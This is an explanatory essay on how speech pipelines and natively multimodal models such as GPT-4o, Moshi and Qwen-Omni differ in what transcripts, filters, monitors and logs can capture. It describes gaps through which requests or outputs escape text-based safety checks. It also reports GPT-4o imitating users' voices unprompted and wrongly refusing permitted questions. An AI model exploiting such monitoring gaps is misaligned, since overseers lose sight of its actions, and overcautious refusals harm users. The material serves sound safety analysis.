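# From speech and vision pipelines to natively multimodal models: what can still be monitored, filtered and logged

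## How speech and vision pipelines work, and what their text is used for

A speech pipeline is a chain of separate programs that lets a person talk with a language model that handles only text. One program turns the speech into text, the language model writes an answer, and another program reads the answer aloud. Researchers often call such a chain a cascade. In a vision pipeline, one model describes a picture in words so that another can answer questions about it. A natively multimodal model, or native model for short, takes in or produces sound or images directly, without first turning them into text.

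A pipeline has to write down what the user said and what it is about to answer. Companies came to rely on this intermediate text (the transcript, caption or written prompt that passes between two stages) for filtering, monitoring and record-keeping. Commercial assistants have been moving from pipelines to native models, which affects safety work because native models do not need this text.

*WavChat* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a survey of spoken dialogue systems, distinguishes pipelines from native models by whether the core language model can itself take in and generate representations of speech. ChatGPT's original voice mode was a pipeline of three models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). OpenAI has since replaced it twice, but pipelines are still common. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues at Salesforce, 2026) reports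 that commercial phone-agent services such as Vapi, Retell and Bland.ai use them. OpenAI also still offers developers a pipeline alongside its native models.

### One spoken turn, stage by stage

Qiu and colleagues built a demonstration of a hospital phone line that books appointments. The caller's audio reaches the server in 20-millisecond slices. A small voice activity detector labels each slice as speech or silence, and ends the caller's turn after 700 milliseconds of silence. Meanwhile, an automatic speech recognition (ASR) program turns the audio into text, producing provisional transcripts while the caller is talking and a final one at the end. Only the final transcript goes to the language model.

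The application adds that transcript to the conversation so far and sends it to the language model, along with the developer's instructions and a list of tools, such as one that looks up a doctor's free hours. The model writes either a reply or a request to run a tool. If it requests a tool, the application runs it, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The model writes its reply a few letters at a time, and a buffer collects the pieces until they make a sentence. The text-to-speech (TTS) program turns each sentence into sound as soon as it is complete, so the caller hears the first sentence while the model is still writing the next.

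The most careful figures on delays come from a freight company's laboratory. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) compares two pipelines that negotiate haulage rates. Both used the same recogniser, language model and synthetic voice, but one ran on the Pipecat software framework and the other on LiveKit. The table lists their medians with those of the Salesforce team.

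| Stage | Receives | Passes on | Typical delay | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-turn detector | Sound | A signal that the caller has finished | 0.58 s, or 2.5 s when unsure (LiveKit) | Popoca Moran and colleagues |
| Speech recognition | Sound | A transcript | 0.23–0.24 s, during the wait above | Popoca Moran and colleagues |
| Language model | Transcript, history, instructions, tool list | A written reply, piece by piece | 0.68–0.69 s to the first piece | Popoca Moran and colleagues |
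| Tool call, if any | A written request | A written result | 1.0–1.1 s | Popoca Moran and colleagues |
| Sentence buffer | Pieces of the reply | Whole sentences | 0.14 s | Qiu and colleagues |
| Text-to-speech | Sentences | Sound | 0.22–0.32 s to the first sound | Qiu and colleagues |

Overlapping the stages saves a good deal of time. Qiu and colleagues estimate that a turn takes 1.6 seconds when each stage waits for the previous one to finish, and they measured 755 milliseconds to the first sound in their streaming version. That measurement covers the language model, the buffer and the synthesiser, but not recognition or the silence that marks the end of the turn, so a caller would wait longer. Popoca Moran and colleagues used a program as the caller and timed the gap from the end of its speech to the first audible words of the answer. The median was 2.6 seconds with Pipecat and 3.1 with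 LiveKit. These times include sending the sound over the network, and about two thirds of the answers involved a tool call.

Vision pipelines are built the same way, with fewer parts. For image input, a captioning model describes a photograph in text such as "a rusty pipe under a kitchen sink", and the language model reads the caption along with the user's question. If the user asks whether the left-hand joint is leaking and the caption does not mention a joint, the language model can only guess. For image output, the language model writes a prompt describing the picture the user wants, and a separate image generator draws from it. An operator can read the caption before the language model answers, and the prompt before the generator draws.

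### How one model can take in sound and images

Before a language model processes text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called a vector. The model receives the sequence of vectors and predicts the next token. The same model can take in anything else that a program can turn into a sequence of vectors of the same size, and natively multimodal models depend on this.

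Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, describe the common plan for speech. An encoder reduces the sound wave, which has thousands of measurements a second, to a much shorter sequence of vectors. An adapter then shortens the sequence further if necessary and reshapes each vector to the size that the language model expects. In a simplified form of their notation, for a model that listens and answers in text:

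next token = Seq( Adapter( Encoder( sound ) ), text so far )

Seq is the language model. No transcript of the sound appears in the formula.

To produce speech as well, a model needs units of sound that it can generate the way it generates words. An audio token is a number that represents a short slice of sound. In one method, which comes from audio compression, an encoder turns each slice into a vector and the software finds the closest match in a learned list of vectors. The match's position in the list is the token. One list is too coarse for good sound, so many systems use several in a row, using each later list to encode what the earlier ones missed. A decoder turns the tokens back into sound.

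The type of token determines how much information about a voice reaches the model. Arora and colleagues distinguish compression tokens, which preserve the speaker's identity and the acoustic detail, from phonetic tokens, which represent the sounds of the language and discard much of what is particular to the speaker. A model that uses phonetic tokens instead of a transcript can therefore still lose part of the voice.

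Models usually divide an image into a grid of small squares, called patches, and turn each patch into a vector. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, divided into patches of 16 by 16, gives 196 patches, which enter the model as a sequence, much as 196 text tokens would. Models that generate images can produce tokens that a decoder converts into pixels.

Most developers build such a model from an existing text model and a pretrained encoder rather than training it from scratch. They connect the two with a new adapter and continue training on a mix of transcribed speech, untranscribed speech, captioned images and ordinary text. The model learns to predict what comes next in all of this data and keeps most of what it had learned from text.

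### Why builders moved

Arora and colleagues give three reasons for moving away from pipelines: they add delay, they discard everything in the voice except the words, and their errors compound from stage to stage. The evidence is stronger for some of these reasons than for others.

The obvious complaint about speech pipelines was delay. People usually leave less than 200 milliseconds between turns in conversation. Tam, Chang and Chen (2026) quote delays of 2 to 5 seconds a turn for pipelines and 200 to 320 milliseconds for native models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o in *The Context Trap*, though they did not time either themselves. In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026) attribute the delay to pipelines running their stages in series.

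By late 2026 the gap in response time had narrowed, at least on the phone. Popoca Moran and colleagues ran their negotiation on GPT-Live, OpenAI's current native voice model, and got a median wait of 2.4 seconds against Pipecat's 2.6, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Pipecat was quicker in answers without a tool call, at 1.8 seconds against 2.1. It had the advantage of running on the same computer as the test program. GPT-Live made some sound about half a second sooner, often an "mm" or a "let me check", which may be much of the reason it seems fast.

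Pipelines lose the speaker's tone, and existing native models had recovered only part of it. *ParaS2S* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with sentences such as "The city is planning to build a new mall near my house", spoken by text-to-speech programs in a happy voice and an angry one, and with real speech from two existing emotion datasets. It scored each reply from 1 to 5 on how well it suited the voice. A pipeline that ignored tone scored 3.2. A text model that received the true emotion as a written label, and passed its answer to an expressive synthesiser, scored 4.7. The best existing native model, Google's Gemini, scored 3.6, closing about a quarter of the gap. The researchers' own model, trained specifically for the task, reached 4.4.

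Jung and Choi (2026) measured compounding errors directly in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*. They turned 1,500 written Korean questions into synthetic speech, added noise, and had a pipeline answer from the transcripts. The language model gave exactly the right answer 73% of the time with the original written questions and 72% with transcripts of clean speech. In the heaviest noise, where the recogniser got about half the characters wrong, this fell to 46%, while a native model built on the same language model scored 56%. In one example, the recogniser turned "the Qing dynasty" into "the first dynasty", which changed the question. Warning the language model that its input might contain recognition errors did not help, which makes sense if the missing information is not in the text.

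Other results favour the pipeline. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that pipelines did better than native models in background noise, the opposite of the Korean finding, so the outcome probably depends on the models compared. In *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), a speech model identified the general request but replaced "rap" with "rock", while a pipeline with a correct transcript got the word right. Tam and colleagues found that two of their three native models lost track of long sales conversations far more than pipeline versions of the same models did. So a builder in 2026 can have good reasons to keep the text even without any interest in safety.

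### Filtering, monitoring and logging

The intermediate text of a spoken turn has three safety uses, and they attach at different places:

```
caller's sound
   -> speech recognition -> TRANSCRIPT -> [filter]
   -> language model -> WRITTEN REPLY -> [filter]
   -> text-to-speech -> sound to the caller

copies of TRANSCRIPT and WRITTEN REPLY -> [monitor], [log]
```

A pipeline allows blocking checks, which text must pass before it reaches the language model or the user. A filter between the recogniser and the language model can remove a credit card number or refuse a forbidden request. A filter between the language model and the synthesiser can stop an answer before it is spoken. OpenAI's developer guide, *Voice agents*, recommends the pipeline for this purpose. Its example stores the transcript, runs policy checks before the language model responds, and generates speech only after the answer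 is approved.

A blocking check adds delay and conflicts with the streaming that makes pipelines tolerable to talk to. Qiu and colleagues estimate that the language model takes 300 milliseconds to produce its first sentence and 800 to produce its whole reply. Waiting for the whole reply before checking it therefore adds about half a second, plus the time the check itself takes. Checking sentence by sentence avoids most of that wait, but the caller may already have heard the start of an answer by the time the check finds a problem in its last sentence.

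A monitor receives a copy of the text during the conversation without delaying it. Because it is a concurrent check, it can step in only after the words have passed, by ending the call, alerting a person or steering the next answer. It has more time and more of the conversation to analyze than a check that holds up the text, so it can detect patterns that no single sentence reveals, such as a caller extracting a forbidden answer in ten harmless pieces.

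Logging comes last and doesn't block anything. The operator stores the transcript, the written reply and any tool calls, and can search them months later when a customer complains or an auditor asks what the system was doing. Text is convenient for this because a person can skim the transcript of a ten-minute call in a minute or two, and a program can search a million transcripts for one phrase.

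### Why the transcript was such a good place to check

The case for checking a pipeline's text rests on its wiring:

```
Pipeline:       sound -> transcript -> reply

Native model:   sound -> reply
                sound -> transcript (a separate run)
```

In a pipeline, the sound affects the reply only through the transcript. If the recogniser turns a whispered recording and a shouted one into the same words, the language model receives identical input both times, and its replies can differ only because it picks words with some randomness. A filter on the transcript therefore has access to everything the language model gets from the caller.

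Access to the transcript does not make a filter competent. If a caller spells out a request in a simple code, a small filter may pass it and a large language model may understand it. The filter also needs the earlier turns and the tool results, because the language model has those too. The pipeline must also be built as its diagram shows. Ji and colleagues describe pipelines that give the language model numerical representations of the voice alongside the transcript to recover emotion, so the transcript is no longer the only input from the caller.

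An operator of a native model can still run a speech recogniser alongside it and check the output, but the model does not use this parallel transcript to produce its reply. The transcript may have every word right and still lack something that shaped the reply, such as a tone of voice or a second person speaking in the background. It may also be wrong where the model was right. The *Robustness* paper reports that a speech model could often recover what a speaker wanted even when the recogniser's transcript was badly garbled. This helps the user, but it also means the model may act on a request that does not appear in the transcript a filter reads.

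How much the two readings differ in practice depends on the model. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* found that the speech model Ultravox was nearly indistinguishable from a matching pipeline, while another speech model, Qwen2-Audio, behaved quite differently.

### What the pipeline's text leaves out

A pipeline's transcript is an exact record of what the language model received, but it can differ from what the caller said. In the freight negotiations, the caller at one point corrected himself, saying "eighteen thousand... no, eighteen thousand five hundred." The recogniser kept the "five hundred" in only 6 of 26 pipeline calls. In the 12 cases where the agent's answer showed which figure it was using, it used the lower one 11 times. The language model repeated the number in its input, so the error came from the recogniser. The log therefore shows why the agent offered what it did, but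 is misleading about what the caller asked for.

The written reply can mislead in the same way. In one Pipecat call, the agent began to raise its offer, the caller murmured "ok" over it, and the agent stopped speaking and registered a deal at 16,500 pesos. The stored conversation appears to show consent because it contains the agent's full message, ending with the question whether they had an agreement, followed by the caller's "Ok." But the caller had heard only the start of the message and never the question. Popoca Moran and colleagues counted 12 agreements without real acceptance among the 25 that the two pipelines registered in their interruption tests, and they needed the recordings to identify them.

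A transcript of a speaker's words doesn't record their tone of voice. If a caller in tears says "I'm fine," the recogniser correctly returns those words, and the language model replies that it is glad to hear it. A filter that checks the text for signs of distress lets the words through, and a monitor reading the same text also misses the distress. Someone who reviews the log a month later finds a pleasant exchange, even though every component worked correctly.

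A builder could add a program that recognises emotion and writes a label into the transcript, so that the language model, the filter and the log all receive "(crying) I'm fine". The 4.7 that Yang and colleagues recorded shows how much such a label can help, but their labels were correct by construction, and real ones would be less reliable. For *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge*, Chen, Ho and colleagues (2026) made synthetic clips in which voice and words disagree, such as a sad "I am fine". In a sample from the whole collection, the majority verdict of three human listeners matched the intended emotion about 65% of the time.

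A native model at least receives the sobbing, but it may not respond to it. Chen and colleagues tested four audio models without special training and found that they recognised a sad voice paired with positive words in at most 2% of cases, because they relied mostly on the words. Further training on such clips considerably improved the three open models. But even if a native model notices the sobbing and gently asks whether the caller would like to talk to someone, the parallel transcript still reads "I'm fine", so the reviewer finds a worried answer to a cheerful remark, with nothing in the text to explain it.

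## ChatGPT's voice mode becomes one model: GPT-4o in 2024

In 2024 OpenAI replaced the pipeline behind ChatGPT's voice mode with a single model, GPT-4o. It was the first such change in a widely used product, and it required several safeguards that the pipeline had not needed.

The pipeline was less than a year old. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023), its open-source recogniser Whisper transcribed the user's words and a new text-to-speech model read the answer aloud. The text-to-speech model could copy a voice from a few seconds of speech, which might have helped fraudsters impersonate people. OpenAI therefore limited it to voice chat and a few partners' projects, and created ChatGPT's five voices with professional actors. The user's recording went only to Whisper, so the text-to-speech model never received it.

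GPT-4o natively handles text, images and sound in a single model. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Hello GPT‑4o* (May 2024), the language model in the old pipeline missed tone, background noise and the presence of several speakers, and could not laugh, sing or express emotion in its answers.

The old voice mode took an average of 2.8 seconds to respond with GPT-3.5 as its language model, and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. GPT-4o could respond in as little as 232 milliseconds and averaged 320, about 17 times faster than the GPT-4 pipeline. Merging the stages probably accounts for only part of this speedup. The choice between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone had changed the average by 2.6 seconds, and GPT-4o was also much faster than GPT-4 at generating text, so a pipeline built around it would have been faster too. The new voice mode still depended on an end-of-turn detector, as Uberti and Malkani explain,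 and OpenAI did not specify whether the 320 milliseconds include that wait.

OpenAI released GPT-4o's text and image features first and held back its audio features for further safety work. It planned a limited audio test with paying subscribers for late June but delayed it by a month for security reasons, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI begins alpha testing new AI voice feature for ChatGPT Plus*. In August, OpenAI published the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's risks, safeguards and safety tests.

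### The safeguards

OpenAI adapted some of its text filters, built new classifiers for sound, and trained the model to refuse certain requests. A classifier here is a small program that sorts input into categories, such as "harmful" and "harmless".

| Safeguard | Works on | Counterpart in the 2023 pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation classifier | Transcripts of the user's speech and of the answer | Yes: the text already existed |
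| Voice classifier | The sound of the answer | None: the synthesiser used only the voice it was given |
| Music filter | The sound of the answer | None: the synthesiser only read text aloud |
| Refusal of harmful requests | The model's behaviour | Yes: the language model's own refusals |
| Refusal to identify or judge a speaker by voice | The model's behaviour | None: the language model received no voice |

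The moderation classifier, which OpenAI already used on written conversations, is the closest equivalent to checking a pipeline's text. For GPT-4o, the company transcribed both sides of the conversation, ran the classifier on the transcripts and blocked the answer if it found content in certain high-severity categories. OpenAI considered erotic and violent speech potentially more evocative or harmful than the same words in writing, so it applied a stricter rule and blocked the answer if the transcript of the user's request contained such language.

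These transcripts are made in parallel with the model's own processing, so a recognition error can hide a request from the classifier even when GPT-4o has understood it. For GPT-4o's answers, OpenAI describes the text it checks as a transcription of the audio output, which suggests that the sound now comes before the text. OpenAI did not publish how much of a forbidden answer a user might hear before the block takes effect.

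In a note to the web version of the card, OpenAI adds that it did not design its measures against erotic and violent speech to cover sounds without words, such as a moan, a scream or gunshots. It had some evidence that GPT-4o refused to produce sound effects in general, but an earlier version could produce them. In *Accidental GPT-4o voice preview*, the software developer Willison (2024) describes a video from a user who had received access by mistake in June. The model told a spooky story and added thunder in the background, which a transcript of the words would not include.

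Music posed a similar problem. A text filter can detect the lyrics of a protected song when a synthesiser reads them out, but GPT-4o could also sing the tune. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for copyrighted material, adapted some of its text filters to spoken conversations, and built filters to detect and block music in the output. For the limited test, it also instructed the model not to sing at all. OpenAI published no accuracy figures for the music filters.

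OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse some requests about what a voice reveals about the speaker. Because the model receives the user's voice, it might recognise a celebrity or guess a stranger's religion. OpenAI trained it not to identify people by their voices, but still to name the source of a famous quotation. If someone reads out "four score and seven years ago", the model should answer that the words are Abraham Lincoln's, as a pipeline could have done from the transcript. An early version correctly refused to identify a speaker in 83% of test cases, and the released version did so in 98%. The early version answered 70% of the questions it should have answered, and the released version answered 83%, so it still wrongly refused about one in six.

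OpenAI also trained the model to refuse questions that a recording can't answer, such as how intelligent a speaker is. For traits that a voice can plausibly reveal, such as an accent, it trained the model to give a cautious answer, such as saying that the speaker sounds British. The share of correct responses on both types of question rose from 60% to 84%. OpenAI lists no separate filter to back up any of these refusals. If the model names a stranger from their voice, the moderation classifier has little to detect, because a name is not harmful language.

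### Answers in the user's own voice

During testing, GPT-4o occasionally began to speak in a voice like the user's without being asked. OpenAI published a recording of one case, in which the model is talking with a red teamer, a tester who looks for ways a system can go wrong. The model suddenly exclaims "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice like the tester's.

This could not have happened in the old pipeline, whose synthesiser had only text and an actor's voice to work from. GPT-4o receives a sample of the chosen actor's voice in its system message, which OpenAI places before the conversation, and OpenAI trained it on ideal answers spoken in that voice. But the user's speech enters the same network, so GPT-4o has at least two voices it could imitate, and only its training makes it use the actor's.

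OpenAI linked some of the cases to short, often inaudible messages from users, such as those produced when someone uses voice mode hands-free in a noisy car or coughs. Spoken conversations also have more turns than written ones, and more of those turns are cut off or garbled. The company did not establish a cause. One plausible explanation is that the model, which predicts what comes next, sometimes continues the user's side when the user's turn contains almost nothing. A pipeline's language model might make the same mistake, but the synthesiser would read the result in the actor's voice.

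A transcript would not reveal this failure. It would show "No!" and the rest of an ordinary sentence, all correctly attributed to the assistant. The moderation classifier would not block any of it, and a person reading the log might notice at most that the outburst was odd.

OpenAI therefore built a separate classifier that checks the audio as GPT-4o generates it, comparing the speaker's voice with the chosen preset voice. If the voices do not match, the system blocks the output and ends the conversation. The classifier needs a little speech to recognise a voice, so a user may still hear the beginning of an imitation. OpenAI did not publish how quickly the classifier reacts.

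OpenAI allowed four voices in the limited test, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI opens limited access to ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode on mobile*. The company had withdrawn another, Sky, in May 2024 during a dispute over its resemblance to the actress Scarlett Johansson. OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* describes a five-month casting process with actors, agencies and directors. In the pipeline, choosing the voices was enough to determine which ones users could hear, but with GPT-4o, OpenAI also had to check that every answer used a chosen voice.

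### How well the voice classifier worked

OpenAI reports that the classifier's recall, the share of real problems it catches, was 1.0, meaning it caught every conversation in the test set in which the voice was wrong. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are justified, was 0.96 in English, so 4 in every 100 alarms were false, and 0.95 in other languages.

The test material included speech in the other preset voices, recordings of various people, and clips in which the model had used a voice from its prompt. The last group matters most because those clips are examples of the failure. OpenAI concluded that the remaining risk was minimal and that the system caught 100% of "meaningful deviations" from the chosen voice. It did not define "meaningful" or publish the number of clips. A perfect score on fifty clips would be much weaker evidence than one on fifty thousand, especially for a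 failure that OpenAI describes as rare.

The precision figure is easy to misread because it depends on how common the problem is in the test set. If half of the test conversations contained a wrong voice, a precision of 0.96 would mean that the classifier wrongly flagged about 4% of the normal ones. If only one real conversation in a thousand had a wrong voice, the same classifier would interrupt about 42 normal conversations for each bad one. OpenAI did not publish what share of its test conversations had a wrong voice, so the true false-alarm rate could be far lower or higher.

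OpenAI acknowledged that false alarms led the system to cut off more conversations than necessary when people spoke languages other than English. Its figure of 0.95 for those languages is an average across roughly the 20 most widely spoken, and the company warned that performance varied among them. The classifier could therefore interrupt speakers of some languages much more often than the average suggests.

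### Testing speech by its words

Most of the safety evaluations reused tests that OpenAI had written for text models. The company converted each written prompt to speech with Voice Engine, its text-to-speech model, and played the result to GPT-4o. It then scored a transcript of the spoken answer:

```
written prompt -> text-to-speech -> GPT-4o -> spoken answer
spoken answer -> transcript -> text classifier -> score
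```

This let OpenAI apply years of existing test material to the new model and compare spoken answers with written ones. The main question was whether refusals learned in text would carry over to speech. GPT-4o scored 0.95 in text and 0.93 in audio on "not unsafe", the share of answers that the classifier did not judge unsafe. On harmless requests, the model avoided unnecessary refusals 81% of the time in text and 82% in audio.

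These figures come from the main part of the card's PDF version. The PDF's appendix gives "not unsafe" scores of 0.99 for text and 1.0 for audio, and the web version's main table also uses these higher figures. The figures for harmless requests also differ, at 0.89 for text and 0.91 for audio. OpenAI does not explain the discrepancy. The model was slightly less safe in speech than in text in the first set of results, and slightly safer in the second. Both sets support OpenAI's conclusion that its refusal training largely carried over to speech, but neither is a good basis for ranking speech against text.

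The appendix also breaks the results down by type of harm. Spoken answers scored 1.0 on extremist propaganda, instructions for self-harm, and violent and non-violent crime. They scored 0.98 on sexual content involving minors and 0.99 on other illegal sexual content. These scores cover only the words, so a refusal in the user's own voice or a harmless sentence read in a menacing tone would have counted as safe.

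OpenAI acknowledged that generated audio can contain background noises, sound effects or an unexpected voice that a transcript does not capture, and proposed using additional classifiers alongside the transcripts. The voice classifier does this for unexpected voices. The card contains no comparable measurement for tone of voice, although the ability to speak with emotion was one of the main reasons for replacing the pipeline.

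In one evaluation of the voice's effect on listeners, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in the United States about their political preferences after they had listened to an audio clip or held a conversation. GPT-4o's clips shifted opinions 78% as much as clips recorded by humans, and its conversations 65% as much as conversations with a person. A week later the effects had almost disappeared. OpenAI rated the voice a low risk for persuasion. But red teamers had worried that false claims might be more convincing when the model spoke them with emotion, and the comparison with human speakers does not show whether they are.

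### Synthetic voices, noise and interruptions

The prompts in these tests were also synthetic, and Voice Engine could not read everything well. For example, OpenAI says a question about polynomials, full of symbols and brackets, made a poor spoken prompt. A wrong answer to such a prompt might be due to either Voice Engine or GPT-4o. OpenAI avoided or rewrote material like this, reasoning that people would rarely say it aloud.

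A more serious concern is that synthetic speech may not resemble the speech of real users. OpenAI tested one aspect of this, the speaker's accent. GPT-4o receives the accent directly, unlike the language model in a pipeline, and could treat people differently because of it. The company trained the model on a wide range of voices, then used Voice Engine to produce the same prompts in 3 of its preset voices and in 27 voices of people from many countries. GPT-4o did marginally worse with the 27 voices on four tests of knowledge and common sense, but the difference was not statistically significant. Its refusals did not vary with the voice. All the voices spoke English, so the result does not extend to other languages.

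OpenAI said its synthetic tests might miss things such as intonation, emotion, background noise and other people talking. It reported anecdotal evidence that the model's safeguards became less reliable when the recording was poor or contained noise or echoes, and when someone interrupted the model, whether by accident or on purpose. OpenAI did not measure either effect and described its countermeasures as undeveloped or still in progress.

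These conditions are common in everyday use of a voice product. People talk to ChatGPT in cars and kitchens, and OpenAI advertised that users could interrupt the new mode. Noisy surroundings weakened the safeguards, and OpenAI also linked them to the model imitating users' voices. A score of 0.93 or 1.0 on clearly spoken synthetic prompts may therefore overstate how safely the model behaves in daily use.

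Human testers covered some of the gap. More than 100 external red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested successive versions of GPT-4o from March to late June 2024. In the last of four phases, 65 of them held live conversations through the iPhone app, as ordinary users would. OpenAI created several of its measured tests in response to their findings. OpenAI also found from their recordings that the voice classifier worked unevenly across languages. But the work was mostly exploratory, and in such work testers can find a failure without learning how often it occurs. When OpenAI prepared GPT-Live for release in 2026, it added evaluations designed for audio to its measured tests.

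## Moshi and Qwen-Omni: speech models that also write text

OpenAI had to transcribe GPT-4o's answers to check them. Other developers have published native models that write their replies as part of producing the speech. Moshi, released by the Paris research lab Kyutai in 2024, generates text and sound together, a fraction of a second at a time. Qwen-Omni, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has one part that writes the reply and another that speaks it. In both designs the text helps determine the sound, so it is closer to a pipeline's written reply than to a parallel transcript. Neither design includes a written version of what the user said.

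### Listening and speaking at once

Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024) built Moshi to remove fixed turns from spoken conversation. A pipeline waits until its detector marks the caller's turn as finished, but people talk over each other for 10 to 20% of their speaking time, and they say "OK" or "I see" without wanting to take over. Moshi is full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. Arora and colleagues call it the first open-source full-duplex dialogue system to take in and produce speech in real time.

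Moshi handles the user's voice and its own as two separate streams. Every 80 milliseconds, it takes in one slice of the user's audio and produces one slice of its own, which may be speech or near-silence. Nothing in the data marks the start or end of a turn. If the user interrupts while Moshi is talking, the model receives the interruption within about one step and can fall silent or carry on. It learned to do this partly from 2,000 hours of phone calls recorded with each speaker on a separate channel. OpenAI's GPT-Live is also full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time.

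Some other models do something similar by alternating short chunks of listening and speaking in one long sequence. *FLM-Audio* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that this can delay a response by up to 2 seconds, because every additional stream makes the sequence longer. Moshi instead adds the vectors for all its streams at each step, so the sequence grows by one position per step however many streams there are.

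### The arithmetic of audio tokens

Kyutai's audio compressor, Mimi, receives 24,000 measurements of the sound wave per second. It divides them into 80-millisecond slices, or 12.5 a second, and encodes each slice as eight audio tokens. Kyutai trained the first token to represent mainly the sounds of the language, while the other seven represent the voice and acoustic detail.

Each token is a position in a list of 2,048 entries, so specifying one takes 11 bits (2^11 = 2,048). The table compares one speaker's audio with the text of the same speech.

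| | Sound | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 12.5 × 8 = 100 | 3–4 |
| Possible values of a token | 2,048 | 32,000 |
| Bits per token | 11 | about 15 |
| Bits per second | 1,100 (1.1 kbit/s) | 45–60 |
| Tokens in five minutes | 30,000 | 900–1,200 |

The text therefore takes up about a twentieth as many bits as the sound. This is only a rough guide to how much information each contains, because some tokens are far more likely than others. But it suggests how much room the sound has for things the words do not determine, such as voice, tone, timing and background noise.

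To keep up with live conversation, Moshi uses a large network that runs 12.5 times a second and a much smaller one that fills in the details. A single language model that generated the audio tokens one after another, as it does with text, would have to run 100 times for each second of speech, which is too slow.

### One step of Moshi

The large network started as Helium, a text model with 7 billion parameters that Kyutai trained for this purpose. At each step it receives 17 tokens from the step before: one text token, eight audio tokens of Moshi's own speech and eight of the user's. It turns the conversation so far into a single vector, called "context" below, and the model then chooses its new tokens in a fixed order:

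```
context        = Large( all tokens from earlier steps )
text token     = Choose( context )
audio token 1  = Small( context, text token )
audio token 2  = Small( context, text token, audio token 1 )
...
audio token 8  = Small( context, text token, audio tokens 1 to 7 )
```

The user's eight tokens come from the microphone. Moshi also learned to predict them, which lets Kyutai simulate both sides of a conversation, but in live use the system discards those predictions.

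Kyutai calls the text stream Moshi's "inner monologue". Moshi takes longer to say a word than to write it, so it fills the gaps in the text with padding tokens, which make up about 65% of the stream in English conversation. When Moshi is silent, the text stream contains only padding. A special token marks the end of the padding before a new word, and an operator can make Moshi start talking immediately by forcing it to choose that token.

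Moshi generates audio tokens 2 to 8 one step after the first, because Kyutai found that a short delay improved the speech. Each step lasts 80 milliseconds. Moshi needs one step to take in a slice of sound and another to complete its own, so its theoretical delay is 160 milliseconds. Kyutai measured 200 milliseconds in practice.

Whichever comes first, the text or the sound, determines the words. Kyutai showed this by changing the offset between them. The same architecture worked as a text-to-speech program when the text ran two seconds ahead of the sound, and as a speech recogniser when it ran two seconds behind. In conversation Moshi uses no offset, so the text for a word appears in the step in which the word begins. The text still guides the speech, but only just ahead of it, because the model generates the text token before the audio tokens in each step.

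### Why Kyutai kept the text

The inner monologue, Moshi's text stream, makes the model much better at talking. Défossez and colleagues gave two versions of an early model three seconds of speech to continue, then transcribed what they produced. The transcripts averaged 602 characters without the text stream and 1,920 with it. Length is a useful measure because weak speech models tend to fall silent. A separate language model also rated the transcripts from the version with the text stream as more natural.

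The researchers then asked full versions of Moshi spoken questions, and gave the same questions in writing to Helium:

| Correct answers | Moshi without text stream | Moshi with text stream | Helium, in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Questions | 9.2% | 26.6% | 32.3% |
| Llama Questions | 21.0% | 62.3% | 75.0% |
| TriviaQA | 7.3% | 22.8% | 56.4% |

The text stream roughly tripled the number of correct answers and required one extra token per step. Kyutai also mixed ordinary written text into Moshi's early training, but this mattered less. A version with the text stream but without the written training text still scored 23.2%, 61.3% and 18.3%.

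These results matter for safety because they give developers a commercial reason to keep text inside a native model. A company is less likely to drop a safeguard to save time or money if it also improves the product. However, that incentive would disappear if a later model spoke equally well without the text.

### The Thinker and the Talker

Alibaba introduced its Thinker-Talker design with Qwen2.5-Omni in 2025 and has kept it in two later generations. The Thinker is a language model that takes in text, sound, images and video, and writes a reply. The Talker is a smaller model that turns the reply into audio tokens, and a decoder turns those into sound. Although the Talker receives more than the text, it resembles the second half of a pipeline, and *STITCH* (2025), a paper on spoken language models, compares it to a text-to-speech program.

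In Qwen2.5-Omni, the Talker also received the Thinker's hidden states, the vectors that the Thinker computes internally while writing. If a filter changed "yes" to "no" in the written reply, the Talker would receive the new word along with vectors computed for the old one, and it is not obvious which would determine the spoken reply.

Alibaba removed these text vectors from the Talker's input in the next generation. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) argues that they add practically nothing to the words themselves. It also points out that other programs, including safety filters, can now step in between the Thinker and the Talker. Such a filter could rewrite the Thinker's reply before passing it to the Talker, the same blocking check that a pipeline allows.

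The Talker still receives features of the user's sound and video, and it has access to the whole conversation:

```
user's sound -> Thinker -> WRITTEN REPLY -> [filter] -> Talker -> sound
user's sound -> audio features -----------------------> Talker
```

Alibaba kept the lower path because some tasks need it. For example, if the model translates someone's speech and should preserve their voice, the Talker needs information about that voice. A filter on the written reply cannot control the information that reaches the Talker through this path.

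The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) adds a separate set of instructions for the Talker. These instructions can describe the desired voice in words or include a recording supplied by the user for the model to copy. In 2023 OpenAI restricted its text-to-speech model because it too could copy a voice from a recording.

Other developers still use hidden states. In *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026), the speaking component receives the sum of a text vector and a vector derived from the hidden states of the component that wrote the text. Two models with a Thinker and a Talker can therefore respond differently to the same edit of the written reply, so an operator who wants to filter that reply needs to know what the Talker receives.

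### How much time a filter would have

A blocking check works only if the text exists before the sound. These designs differ greatly in how far the text runs ahead of the sound. For example, a sentence of 20 text tokens takes about six seconds to say at three or four tokens a second.

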